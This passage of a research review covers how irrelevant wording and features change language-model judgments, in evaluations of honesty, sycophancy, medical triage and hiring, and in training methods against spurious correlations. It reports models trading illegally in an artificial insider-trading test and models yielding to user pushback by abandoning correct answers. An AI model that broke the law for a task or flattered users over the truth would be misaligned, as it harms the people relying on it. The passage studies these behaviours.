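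A safety test with a single prompt would have given a precise but misleading result. If a model breaks the law in none of 300 trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but only for that wording. With another wording, the same model would have broken the law often. All four models that traded illegally did so more often with the published text than they did, on average, with the variants. The experimenters suggest that the original may contain subtle hints that the rewrites removed, or that the models had learned from the published paper.

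The firm's name is clearly irrelevant, but some of the full rewrites changed more than style. One raised the stock's loss from 7% to 8% and had the colleague say the deal would be announced "tomorrow", which arguably makes the tip more valuable. The scenario is also artificial, so the rates aren't estimates of how often a real trading agent would break the law.

### Wording in alignment evaluations

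Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended, for example by being honest. A five-day project in mid-2026 measured how rewording these evaluations affects their results. It tested 14 models on three evaluations, which covered honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The project applied 26 variations to the evaluations, ranging from surface changes such as formatting and typos to deeper ones such as sentiment and hypothetical framing.

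The results did not support the researchers' expectations that deeper changes would have larger effects and that more capable models would be steadier. The same variation could raise one model's score and lower another's. The main exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased sycophancy. This effect was weaker in more capable models, although a few of the least capable Llama models accounted for much of that trend. In the sycophancy evaluation, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence from the other two evaluations was less clear.

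The project was too small to rule out moderate effects. The honesty and persuasion evaluations each used two base prompts and repeated every variation four times, which gave eight answers per model for each variation. If a model is honest half the time, its measured rate over eight answers has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, which left little room for them to move in one direction.

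### Moral advice

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this noise directly in a much larger experiment. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Small edits to the posts, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. But asking again without any edits changed 4–13%, depending on the model, so the edits may have had little effect of their own.

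Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above the noise. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and judged that all preserved the central conflict. But the retellings also removed the forum's language and made the narrator's stance more neutral. How people describe their own quarrels can be evidence of how they behaved, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

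The layout of the task is easier to call irrelevant, since who was at fault doesn't depend on where the instructions appear or whether a model explains its verdict before or after giving it. Yet two layouts that differed in these ways produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases. The sample contained equal numbers of each main type of verdict, including "no one at fault", the type most likely to flip, so agreement might be higher on an ordinary mix of posts.

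### Cue following and sycophancy

A cue is text in a prompt that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I think it's B". Cue following means moving towards that answer, and is called sycophancy when the model is deferring to a user's opinion or wishes. A user's mistaken opinion pushes the model towards that mistake, whereas a typo may push different answers in different directions.

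Recent measurements of how often models yield to pressure vary widely. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and asserting a false claim changed 15–34%. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models correct student solutions to 200 engineering problems, with a message insisting the work was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the correct solutions.

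A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it upheld correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but upheld only 78.0% of the correct solutions, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% and upheld 92.5%. The student's message wasn't entirely irrelevant, because it said that a professor and the textbook's answer key disagreed with the work. That would normally be some evidence of a mistake, although the models could check the solution themselves. Apostolakis and colleagues also didn't ask a neutral question about the same correct work, so the models might have rejected some of it without any pressure.

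Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, include such a control. They replay a conversation in which a model has already answered, add one line of pushback and ask for the answer again. In the control they delete that line and leave everything else unchanged. The effect of the pushback is then

flip rate with the line − flip rate without it

On 240 moral questions, they compared a fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion with a mild challenge that didn't propose an answer. Four of the models responded as follows:

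| Model | Effect of opposite opinion (points) | Effect of mild challenge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings under stated opinions and under challenges had an average correlation of −0.01, so a benchmark that uses only one kind of pushback can't show how models rank under the other. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks each use a single template for the pushback. Results also depend on the choice of questions, since the opposite opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's answers to a question were divided than when 21 repeated answers all agreed.

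A flip can also be an improvement. Huang and Zhang repeated the test on arithmetic problems, where they knew the right answers. Under the stated opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, mainly because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually showed no new work. A simple flip rate does not distinguish between these behaviours. *FIGS* (2026) makes a similar criticism of SycEval, an earlier benchmark whose overall sycophancy rate includes corrections as well as cases where the model gave in. Training that reduces cue following therefore has to leave a model able to correct itself.

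### The wording of yes/no questions

The wording of a question can hint at an answer without stating an opinion. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) rephrased yes/no questions with synonyms, antonyms, phrases that seek agreement, and stronger versions of those phrases. Many models said "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement. Antonyms caused particular difficulty. They normally reverse the right answer, as when "Is the shop open?" becomes "Is the shop closed?", so a model that says "Yes" to both is inconsistent. Some of these tendencies were present after pretraining, and later training didn't fully remove them.

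The direction of the bias varies between models. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) found that framing influenced all 14 models it tested as judges, but Llama models tended to agree with the framed statement and GPT models tended to reject it.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as naming a cat. On average, models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. Agreement fell to 41% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68% when the sentence ended in "maybe?". Part of that rise may be legitimate, because "maybe" can turn the question into whether Luna might be better, which is easier to agree with.

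When users said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Newer models in most families resisted "right?" more than older ones did, but given this result, that may not mean developers had reduced sycophancy. The apparent resistance also depended on how the neutral question was worded. With "Should I go with Luna?" as the baseline, adding "right?" to the matching statement lowered agreement by 17.0 points instead of 7.1. When the prompt named both possible cat names, the drop was only 1.4 points.

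### Clinical advice

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best recent test of clinical advice, compares models with doctors on 1,954 medical cases. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, and rewrote patients' messages to sound more emotional or less certain. Five models then decided whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician in person, or receive a test or referral. Physicians reviewed 671 of the cases. Three physicians read the original version of each case, and their majority decision served as the correct answer. No physician saw more than one version of a case.

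On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Making patients' messages more emotional and colloquial lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points. The models were also more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and the edits often increased this tendency.

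These details aren't always irrelevant. Anxious language may reflect worse symptoms, and a patient's sex can affect how likely a disease is. The researchers used a list of keywords to exclude cases involving conditions such as pregnancy or prostate cancer from the gender edits, but such a list can't catch every condition that is more common in one sex. They therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the edit. The average changes in accuracy across the four kinds of edit were:

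| Model | Manage at home (points) | In-person visit (points) | Test or referral (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

Since each decision is a yes or a no, the share of decisions that changed is at least as large as the loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-32B therefore changed at least 19.5% of its decisions about tests and referrals in cases where the physicians' majority didn't change. Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but the comparison favors them because the researchers selected cases where physicians' answers were stable. An unchanged majority also doesn't prove that two versions are medically equivalent. All five models are older than the current generation.

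### Hiring decisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

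GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave different answers to the two names in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. It favored the White name in 953 of these pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black names. The largest gap in favor of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2%.

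A model can have a small gap and still be influenced by names, because flips in opposite directions cancel. GPT-5.4 mini's gap was 0.14 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet GPT-5.4 mini, like the other newer models, flipped on at least 547 pairs, so names changed at least 2.3% of its paired decisions.

A name can hint at an applicant's income or education, but employers have good reason to treat it as irrelevant when the applications already state the same qualifications. Some of the flips may not be due to race. Every pair contrasted a White name with a Black one, so the experiment doesn't show how often switching between two names from the same group would change the decision. The models also gave one-word answers with no visible reasoning, unlike some hiring tools.

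Other hiring tests change details that are less clearly irrelevant. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave each of 2,484 résumés male and female versions, and all five models estimated average salaries 0.98–2.82% higher for the male versions. But the versions also described the applicants differently, for example as a "technical lead" or a "people manager", and an employer might reasonably pay those roles differently. When both versions of 300 résumés were given the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

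### Noise and forced choices in hiring tests

Name changes may mostly affect decisions that were already unstable. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the applicant's name. They also ran each prompt twice with the same name. When a name change caused an unusually large shift in how a summary described the applicant's suitability, rerunning the prompt with the same name also caused a large shift in 72–88% of cases. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%. An employer could therefore find many of these cases by repeating the prompt, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

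The summaries also show that group averages can hide instability. GPT-4o-mini's scores differed consistently between racial and gender groups when it scored the résumés directly. These differences disappeared when it saw only the sentence about the applicant's suitability, which didn't mention the name. But the chance that two otherwise identical applicants would fall on opposite sides of a typical cutoff rose from 5.6% to 8.8%.

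The way a test asks for a decision can create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine open-weight models to choose between résumés that differed in hints about ethnic background. When the models had to pick a winner, minority applicants appeared to succeed only 0.39 times as often as Anglo applicants. The models also tended to choose whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disadvantage vanished. When the models scored each résumé separately, the average difference was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Their yes/no shortlisting decisions added little evidence, because most models shortlisted everyone.

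## Experiments that remove, plant or reweight a known irrelevant feature

Researchers can find out what in a model's training makes it respond to an irrelevant feature by changing the training data, or how much each example counts, and comparing the resulting models. They need to know the feature in advance to remove it, plant it or sort the examples by it.

### Removing the feature

Khani and Liang compared full models, which receive a spurious feature as an input, with core models, which don't. In one experiment, small networks judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. The photographs came from CelebA, the face dataset that Sagawa and colleagues used for hair colour. The full model also received a label for the spurious feature, which was whether the person was wearing earrings. Each network trained on 1,000 labelled photographs, and the accuracies below are averages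 over 50 runs. The last column shows a core model with an extra training stage called robust self-training.

| People in the test photographs | Share of photographs | Full model | Full model, robust accuracy | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| No lipstick, no earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 58.7% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
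| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 76.4% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the earrings label lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point and raised robust accuracy by 15.8 points, from 66.7% to 82.5%. The core model never receives the label, so its accuracy and robust accuracy are equal. Accuracy changed much more within groups than on average, rising by 25.8 points for people wearing only earrings and falling by 10.9 points for people wearing both.

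Each image in the second dataset showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the task was to name the left one. The spurious feature was the label of the right digit, which matched the left in 90% of the images. Removing this feature lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% and raised robust accuracy from 47.3% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on mismatched pairs.

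In the third dataset, the task was to detect toxic Wikipedia comments, and the spurious features were 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". In the core model's input, the same placeholder replaced every term. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, while robust accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.0%. Among non-toxic comments, the largest difference in accuracy between identity terms shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8. But for comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and fell by 40 points on the toxic ones.

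Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because a remark can be toxic about one group and harmless about another. Biased labels may also make the loss look larger than it is. For example, Khani and Liang point out that the dataset labels "username is gay" as toxic.

Only the comment experiment removed the feature from the input. In the other two, the core model's input image still contained the earrings or the right-hand digit, and only the label was missing. A network that ignored the right-hand digit should be about equally accurate on matching and mismatched pairs. The core model scored 94.8% on matching pairs and 64.1% on mismatched pairs, so it was evidently still using that digit. Its robust accuracy shows only that changing the label has no effect.

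### When removal raises the error

Removal can lower accuracy even when the core features fully determine the answer. In Khani and Liang's linear model, the training examples don't cover every direction in which the core features can vary. For a test example, let p be the part of the label that depends on the uncovered directions, and let r be the part of the spurious feature that depends on them. The core model has learned nothing about these directions, so it estimates p as 0. The full model estimates it as wr, where w is its weight on the spurious feature. The average squared errors are

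core model: E[p²]

full model: E[(p − wr)²] = E[p²] − 2wE[pr] + w²E[r²]

Removing the feature therefore raises the error exactly when

2wE[pr] > w²E[r²]

The full model's estimate must have the right sign overall and must not overshoot by too much. This happens when the label and the spurious feature are related in the uncovered directions roughly as they were in the training data.

The averages are over test examples, so removing the same spurious feature can help one group and hurt another. Suppose the core features are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example is z = [1, 0, 0]. The full model gives the spurious feature a weight of 1, which amounts to a weight of 2 on z₂ and −2 on z₃, while the core model gives both a weight of 0. For a group that varies only in z₂, with variance 1, the full model's error is 0 and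 the core model's is 4. For a group that varies only in z₃, with the same variance, the full model's error is 16 and the core model's is still 4.

More labelled data covers more directions. In the paired-digit experiment, the accuracy gap between the full and core models shrank as Khani and Liang added labelled images.

### Removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another

A model with several spurious features can spread its weight among them. If a developer removes one, the model may put more weight on the others. Khani and Liang give an example with two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and a label of 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and the other core features at 0, so s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and the label is 2. The smallest-norm fit gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of ⅔ each. Without s₂, it gives z₁ and s₁ a weight of 1 each, so the prediction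 becomes 50% more sensitive to s₁.

The removal can also increase errors on the core features. The weight on s₁ implies a weight on z₂ of −2 before the removal and −3 after it, while the correct weight is 2. Error therefore rises for a group that varies mainly in z₂.

The effect was small in the CelebA experiment. When the network received labels for both hair colour and earrings, its accuracy was 83.9% and its robust accuracy was 68.5%. Without the hair colour label, these fell to 83.5% and 66.7%, so the gap between them widened from 15.4 points to 16.8. Accuracy on people wearing only earrings, already the group with the lowest accuracy, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

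### Recovering accuracy with unlabelled data

Robust self-training, which researchers first developed for adversarial perturbations, can recover some of the accuracy that removal costs. The developer trains a full model on the labelled examples and uses it to label a large number of unlabelled ones. The developer then trains a core model on both sets, minimizing

Σ loss(M(z, 0), y) + η Σ loss(M(zᵘ, 0), F(zᵘ, sᵘ))

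plus a penalty on complexity. M is the new model, F is the full model, the superscript u marks unlabelled examples, and η sets how much they count. Replacing the spurious feature with 0 means that M never receives it. F does need it, so someone has to record the spurious feature for the unlabelled examples too.

In the linear theory, with enough unlabelled examples, M makes the same predictions as F whenever the spurious feature follows its usual formula. M learns from the unlabelled data how that feature depends on the core features, and uses that relationship instead of the feature. Editing only the separate input for the spurious feature therefore doesn't change M's predictions.

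With 50,000 unlabelled images, self-training raised the core model's accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2% on CelebA and from 92.1% to 92.7% on the paired digits, where it equalled the full model. On the comments, self-training raised accuracy from 89.0% to 89.6%. The self-trained model only partly reproduced the full model's mistakes, although the theory predicts that it would copy them too. On people wearing only earrings, it scored 58.7%, close to the core model's 59.1% and far above the full model's 33.3%.

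This robustness is limited in the same way as before. The self-trained network can learn to detect earrings in the photograph and respond to them as the full model responds to the earring label, so editing them out might still change its answer.

### Planting patterns in language-model training

Planting a feature lets researchers control how strongly it correlates with the right answer. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, did this with three methods of training a language model after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses answers marked individually as good or bad.

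The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, planted nine patterns in training data for maths problems, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. Some patterns were irrelevant markers, such as a date that appeared in the good answers but not the bad ones. Others restricted the training data, for example to maths problems with answers from 1 to 5. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the data. With three sizes of Llama model, this made 162 trained models, which the researchers tested on wider ranges of questions. The table shows accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three sizes:

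| Pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contains a common word such as "the" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: result is from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: contains a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: contains a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
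| Documents: comes from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: uses a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On the two remaining instruction tasks, average accuracy was below 14% for every method at both levels, which left little room for a decline.

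Planted words and dates changed accuracy by no more than 2.4 points, but the models may still have learned them. For example, a model could add unnecessary dates to correct answers without losing accuracy. The largest losses came from patterns that affected what the answer was or where the model looked for it. After SFT on data in which 90% of the good answers were "no answer", accuracy on ordinary questions about documents fell to 10.8%.

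Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task, since SFT was usually more accurate on documents and the two preference methods were more accurate on maths. DPO was the most stable, never losing more than 3.0 points. But SFT also trained the models harder, using a learning rate four to seven times higher than the other two methods and going through the data three times instead of once. DPO may have been more stable partly because it changed the models less. The experiment also had no version without the pattern, so any harm already present at 10% wouldn't appear in the comparison.

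### Two features that always occur together

In a series of experiments in 2026, researchers planted pairs of features that always occurred together in training. In one, a model learned to separate two categories of text, where everything in one was Spanish code and everything in the other was English prose. It could reach 100% accuracy by recognizing either the language or the code. The researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules give opposite answers, and it classified the texts by language.

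They repeated this with 37 features, fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 663 pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both possible combinations, so that another model saw English code and Spanish prose. For each pair, they measured how strongly the model favored feature A over feature B when the two conflicted, using log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers). The result was roughly

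preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

where each feature has a single strength, much like a chess player's rating. Using strengths estimated from the other pairs, the experimenters correctly predicted which feature would win in 92.4% of cases.

Language and unusual spelling, such as replacing letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies may therefore learn style instead if the lies in its training data also share a style. In a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features became stronger, and harmful advice strengthened the most.

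The experimenters also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. For these, a short calculation suggests where strength comes from. Suppose switching feature A shifts the average activation by a vector a, and switching B shifts it by b. The two training categories then differ by a + b, and a simple probe scores each text along that direction. A test text that has A's value from the first category and B's value from the second lies at (a − b)/2 from the midpoint, so its score is

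(a − b)·(a + b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations more. This matched the probes' behaviour well but described fine-tuned models less accurately.

Breaking the perfect correlation between the two features usually helped. In one test, the experimenters added a third combination to the training data, such as English code, and labelled it by the weaker feature. The fine-tuned model then classified the missing fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases. This generally failed when one feature was much stronger than the other, and most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. When the experimenters added individual counterexamples, their number mattered more than their share of the data. The statistical skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described depends instead on the share.

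Stating the intended feature in the prompt during training also made fine-tuned models rely on it more in most cases, but had little effect on probes. Models came to rely on the same feature whether they were trained with SFT or DPO, at least when one feature in the pair was clearly stronger. This is a further reason to suspect that training settings explain some of the differences in Shuieh and colleagues' results.

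These findings are less certain than the number of experiments suggests. Language models wrote the test passages, and AI agents ran much of the work. The person in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer for nearly every input.

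### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Developers can also leave the examples as they are and change how much each one counts. Sagawa and colleagues did this in 2019 with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Instead of the overall average loss, group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimize over models: max over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

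Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable, because a different group may become the worst after every update. Group DRO instead keeps a weight q_g for each group and adjusts the weights gradually. At each step it computes

q_g ← q_g × e^(ηL_g), then divides all the weights by their sum

and updates the model to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. The number η controls how quickly the weights change.

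Suppose the four groups of cow and camel photographs start with equal weights of 0.25, the loss is 0.1 in each of the two large groups and 1.1 in each of the two mismatched ones, and η is 1. After one step, each large group has a weight of about 0.13 and each mismatched group about 0.37, so the mismatched photographs have 73% of the weight although they are 5% of the data. A smaller η would produce the same shift over more steps.

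Changing the weights was not enough on its own. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves group DRO with almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that it worked much better with a strong penalty on large weights, or when they stopped training early, because the network could then no longer fit everything. The Waterbirds test results were:

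| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, full training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With ERM, the same restrictions greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. A network that can't fit every example will make some errors, and under ERM these fall in the smallest groups, where they add least to the average error. On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings did no better than ERM on the worst group (41.1% for both), but it reached 88.3% with early stopping.

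Models also overfit small groups more. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a number the developer chooses. If C is 1, this adds 0.2 for a group of 25 and about 0.05 for a group of 475. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

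Sampling every group equally often is simpler than group DRO and did nearly as well on Waterbirds. After a wider search for good settings, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. But on MNLI's sentence pairs, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4% and well below group DRO's 77.7%. Some groups are harder to learn than others, and equal sampling doesn't adjust for this.

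Average accuracy can fall much more on more complicated data. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained more than 5,000 models to compare eight methods, including group DRO. All eight performed poorly when there were more groups or classes. On a dataset with four classes and 16 groups, ERM had 96.0% average accuracy and 29.3% worst-group accuracy. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy to 69.9% but lowered average accuracy to 79.1%. The results also depended heavily on the training settings, and a poor choice could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%.

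### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned to recognize birds. In most classifiers, the earlier layers compute a representation, and the last layer uses it to make the prediction. The representation can contain good information about the bird even if the last layer gives most of the weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that this was often the case, and proposed a simple remedy called deep feature reweighting. The developer keeps all the layers except the last, and trains a new last layer on the network's representations of a small set of examples in which every group is the same size. The network should not have seen these examples before. To make the result more stable, the developer trains ten such layers on different balanced samples and averages their weights.

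In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used this procedure to find out what group DRO improves. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no special training method beat ERM by more than 1–2 points once both had retrained last layers. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features, and hardly at all from learning the core features better.

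The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a stronger pretrained network with ERM, retrained its last layer, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On satellite photographs from different parts of the world, the same approach reached only 50%, though this was a record at the time. They also found that networks with higher accuracy on i.i.d. data had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. Networks with higher i.i.d. accuracy thus seem to represent core features better, but the last layer may still need retraining before the network uses them.

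Retraining the last layer can only help if the earlier layers have learned the core features, which would explain why these results differ from those of Shah and colleagues. Their networks learned nothing usable from photographs of cars and trucks when a simple digit also identified the class. The digit was right every time, so the networks could classify the images without learning anything else. Waterbirds includes some birds on mismatched backgrounds, and the networks trained on it had already learned about objects in pretraining.

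### Very small minority groups

Most tests of these methods had hundreds of minority examples. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested them under much harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained networks from scratch, usually on only 800 images. In the dataset versions shown below, the spurious feature matched the label 98% of the time, which left eight training images in each minority group. The exception was a medical dataset of ovarian follicles, which they used unaltered and which had 93 training images in its smallest group.

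They then tried to correct each network with five methods. The most successful overall was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer, and then asks an expert whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images:

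| Task (spurious feature) | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colouring) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

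Retraining the last layer helped much less than in earlier work, except on the follicles. Delzer and Bender had no spare data, so they retrained it on images the network had already been trained on. In each of the first four tasks they used only 32 images, eight from each group. The network usually classified all 32 correctly before retraining, so there was almost no error left to learn from. For the follicles they had 372 images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

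This result is compatible with the earlier finding that standard training often learns the core features, because Kirichenko and colleagues had advised retraining on new images and the networks in the earlier experiments were pretrained. The new result shows that retraining the last layer isn't a reliable remedy when minority examples are scarce. Group DRO was also at some disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender applied it only after the networks had learned the spurious feature, rather than from the start of training.

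CFKD, however, used a second network, trained on data without the spurious correlation, in place of a human expert. The other methods had no such help. Even with this help, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% in a version of the tissue task where only one group was rare, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

Choosing the training settings was also difficult because the validation sets usually had only two images from each minority group. With two images, a network's measured accuracy on that group had to be 0%, 50% or 100%.

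Group DRO and last-layer retraining also need someone to record the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to infer it with a program that clusters images by which parts influenced the network's prediction. This worked well for the brightness of a plain background but failed for gender, because the program often grouped the celebrity photographs by background colour instead. In one version of the watermark task, only 20% of the images that the program assigned to a minority group belonged there.

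### Why high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee a low flip rate

Group DRO and last-layer retraining aim to improve worst-group accuracy. This is measured on unaltered examples, so it can miss predictions that would flip if the irrelevant feature changed. Khani and Liang similarly note that fairness measures that compare groups guarantee nothing for individuals.

Suppose that in the 1,000 cow and camel photographs, the 950 with the usual background show the animal from far away and the 50 with a mismatched background are close-ups. A model that used the background for distant animals and the shape for close-ups would classify every photograph correctly, so its worst-group accuracy would be 100%. But swapping the backgrounds would reverse its answer on all 950 distant shots, a flip rate of 95%. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this reliance on the background because the photographs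 include no distant cows on sand or distant camels on grass.

High worst-group accuracy limits flips if the groups differ only in the spurious feature. An altered photograph is then like a natural member of the group it joins, and the model should be about as accurate on it. With two possible answers, a flip means the model is wrong on one version, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two groups' error rates. On Waterbirds, if the birds in the different groups are otherwise alike, group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 91.4% allows a flip rate of up to 17.2%.

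The CelebA results show that a model can have high accuracy on a group and still flip many of its predictions there. The full model was right about 95.0% of the people wearing both lipstick and earrings, its best result for any group. Its robust accuracy on them was 76.4%, so changing the earrings label turned at least 18.6% of its answers in that group from right to wrong. Worst-group accuracy would have pointed to a problem here, because the model scored only 33.3% on people wearing earrings alone. The results for group DRO and last-layer retraining are all accuracies on unaltered examples, so they don't show how many of those models' predictions would flip.

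## Trials of objectives that penalize sensitivity to irrelevant changes

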